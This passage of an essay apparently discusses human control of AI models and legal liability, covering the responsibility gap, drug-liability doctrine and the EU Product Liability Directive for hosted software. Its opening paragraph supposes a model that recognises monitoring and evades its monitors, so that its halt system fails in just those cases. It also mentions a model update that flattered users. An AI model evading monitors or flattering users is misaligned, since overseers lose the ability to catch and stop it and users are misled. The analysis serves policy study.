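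Engineers who calculate the reliability of a halt system also have to be careful about assuming that its failures are unrelated to the model's, as Butler and Finelli warned about backup software. If a model has a 1% chance of causing serious trouble and the halt system has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000 if the two are unrelated. But a model that recognises tests might also recognise monitoring. If the trouble consists of the model evading its monitors, the halt system is most likely to fail in exactly those cases, and the chance of both could be close to 1 in 100.

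### Who is responsible if nobody understands the system?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they had enough control over it, meaning they could have known how it would behave and acted differently. If a lift falls because an engineer chose too thin a cable, the engineer is responsible because they should have known it could break. But nobody wrote the rules that a trained system follows, and its makers often can't predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of the harm such machines cause, and that society would have to either stop using them or face the gap.

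Continuing control closes much of this gap. OpenAI may not have foreseen how much its update would flatter people. But its managers would have been at fault in the ordinary way if they had left the update in place for a month after the complaints, or if they had released a model they had no way to stop. The gap is widest for the first harm of a new kind, which nobody was looking for.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set a more demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They require a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. At least one of those people must also understand what the system can do and how it might affect the world, and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The understanding required is mostly of effects, so a psychiatrist who prescribes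 lithium could meet this requirement without knowing the drug's mechanism. Someone who releases a general-purpose model would find it much harder to meet, because nobody can list its possible effects.

The requirement to respond to relevant facts does call for some knowledge of the mechanism. If the retina model's answers depended on the brand of camera, it would fail this requirement even at clinics where its answers happened to be right, and those clinics would have trouble detecting the failure from the answers alone.

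One reply to such demands is that people have always directed minds they don't understand. A rider controls a horse, and a manager directs an employee, without knowing how either brain works. In *The New Breed* (2021), the robot ethicist Kate Darling recommends animals as a model for thinking about robots. The law also assigns liability without this knowledge. In common-law countries, somebody who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were, and an employer has to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work.

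The comparison with horses and employees is a good argument that companies can be held liable for systems they don't understand, but a weaker argument that those systems are safe to use. People have thousands of years of experience with horses. Employees can say what worries them and have their own reasons to avoid trouble. A fault in a hosted model can also spread beyond one workplace, which an employee's lapse rarely does.

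### Liability for drugs and for software

American law has long given some protection to the makers of useful drugs that can't be made safe. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the law that judges often follow, calls such products "unavoidably unsafe". Its example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could seriously injure people but was worth giving because untreated rabies kills. The maker isn't strictly liable for such injuries if it prepared the product properly and gave adequate warning. The rule also covers new drugs whose safety nobody can yet guarantee, if experience so far justifies selling them. In 1988 California's highest court applied this protection to all prescription drugs, while courts in many other states decide drug by drug whether it applies.

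A drug maker must still keep its warnings up to date. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a risky way. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that it was not liable because the FDA had approved its label. In 2009 the US Supreme Court upheld her damages because the company could have strengthened the warning itself.

The excuse for unavoidably unsafe products fits a hosted AI model badly. Wyeth couldn't alter a vial it had already sold, but the provider of a hosted model can often correct a known fault, so harm that an update would have prevented was avoidable. The excuse also assumes that a warning will reach someone who can weigh the risk, usually a doctor. A chatbot's user may have no such adviser, and a stranger whom the user harms gets no warning at all. American courts are still working out whether software counts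 as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot app as one in allowing a claim about its design to proceed.

Under European Union law, a maker that keeps control of its software can be liable for defects that arise after release. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. But it can't do so if the cause was a faulty update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was within its control. A maker that can supply updates counts as having control.

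The directive also makes it easier to sue over products that nobody can explain. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume there was one unless the maker proves otherwise. A patient misdiagnosed by the retina model wouldn't have to explain its weights in court. The court can also order the maker to hand over evidence and present it in an easily understandable form.

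Makers still aren't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that matters a great deal when the mechanism is unknown. For a drug that has left its maker's control, this generally means the knowledge available when the company put it on the market. For a hosted model, the period also includes the time the maker keeps control, so a provider probably can't rely on the state of knowledge at launch if researchers have since found a way to detect the fault. Member states may vary this defence. Finland excludes it, and Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

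The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, but many countries were slow to write it into national law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and another twelve had drafts. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament. An injured person generally can't use a directive directly against a company, so courts in countries that miss the deadline will have to apply the older national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

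The directive may give companies a reason to keep less control over their products, because their liability for later faults lasts only as long as that control. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A company that gives away a model's weights as part of its business isn't exempt, and it remains liable for defects the model had when the weights were published. But it could argue that it no longer controls the copies people have downloaded, and so isn't responsible for failing to update them. Anyone who substantially modifies such a copy and supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability, but may be much harder to find than the original publisher and much less able to pay.

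The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover someone who loses a job because of a faulty AI assessment but suffers none of these harms. It may also not cover harm that a model causes during testing, because a maker isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. A separate 2022 proposal would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened before the agents' commercial release. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split.
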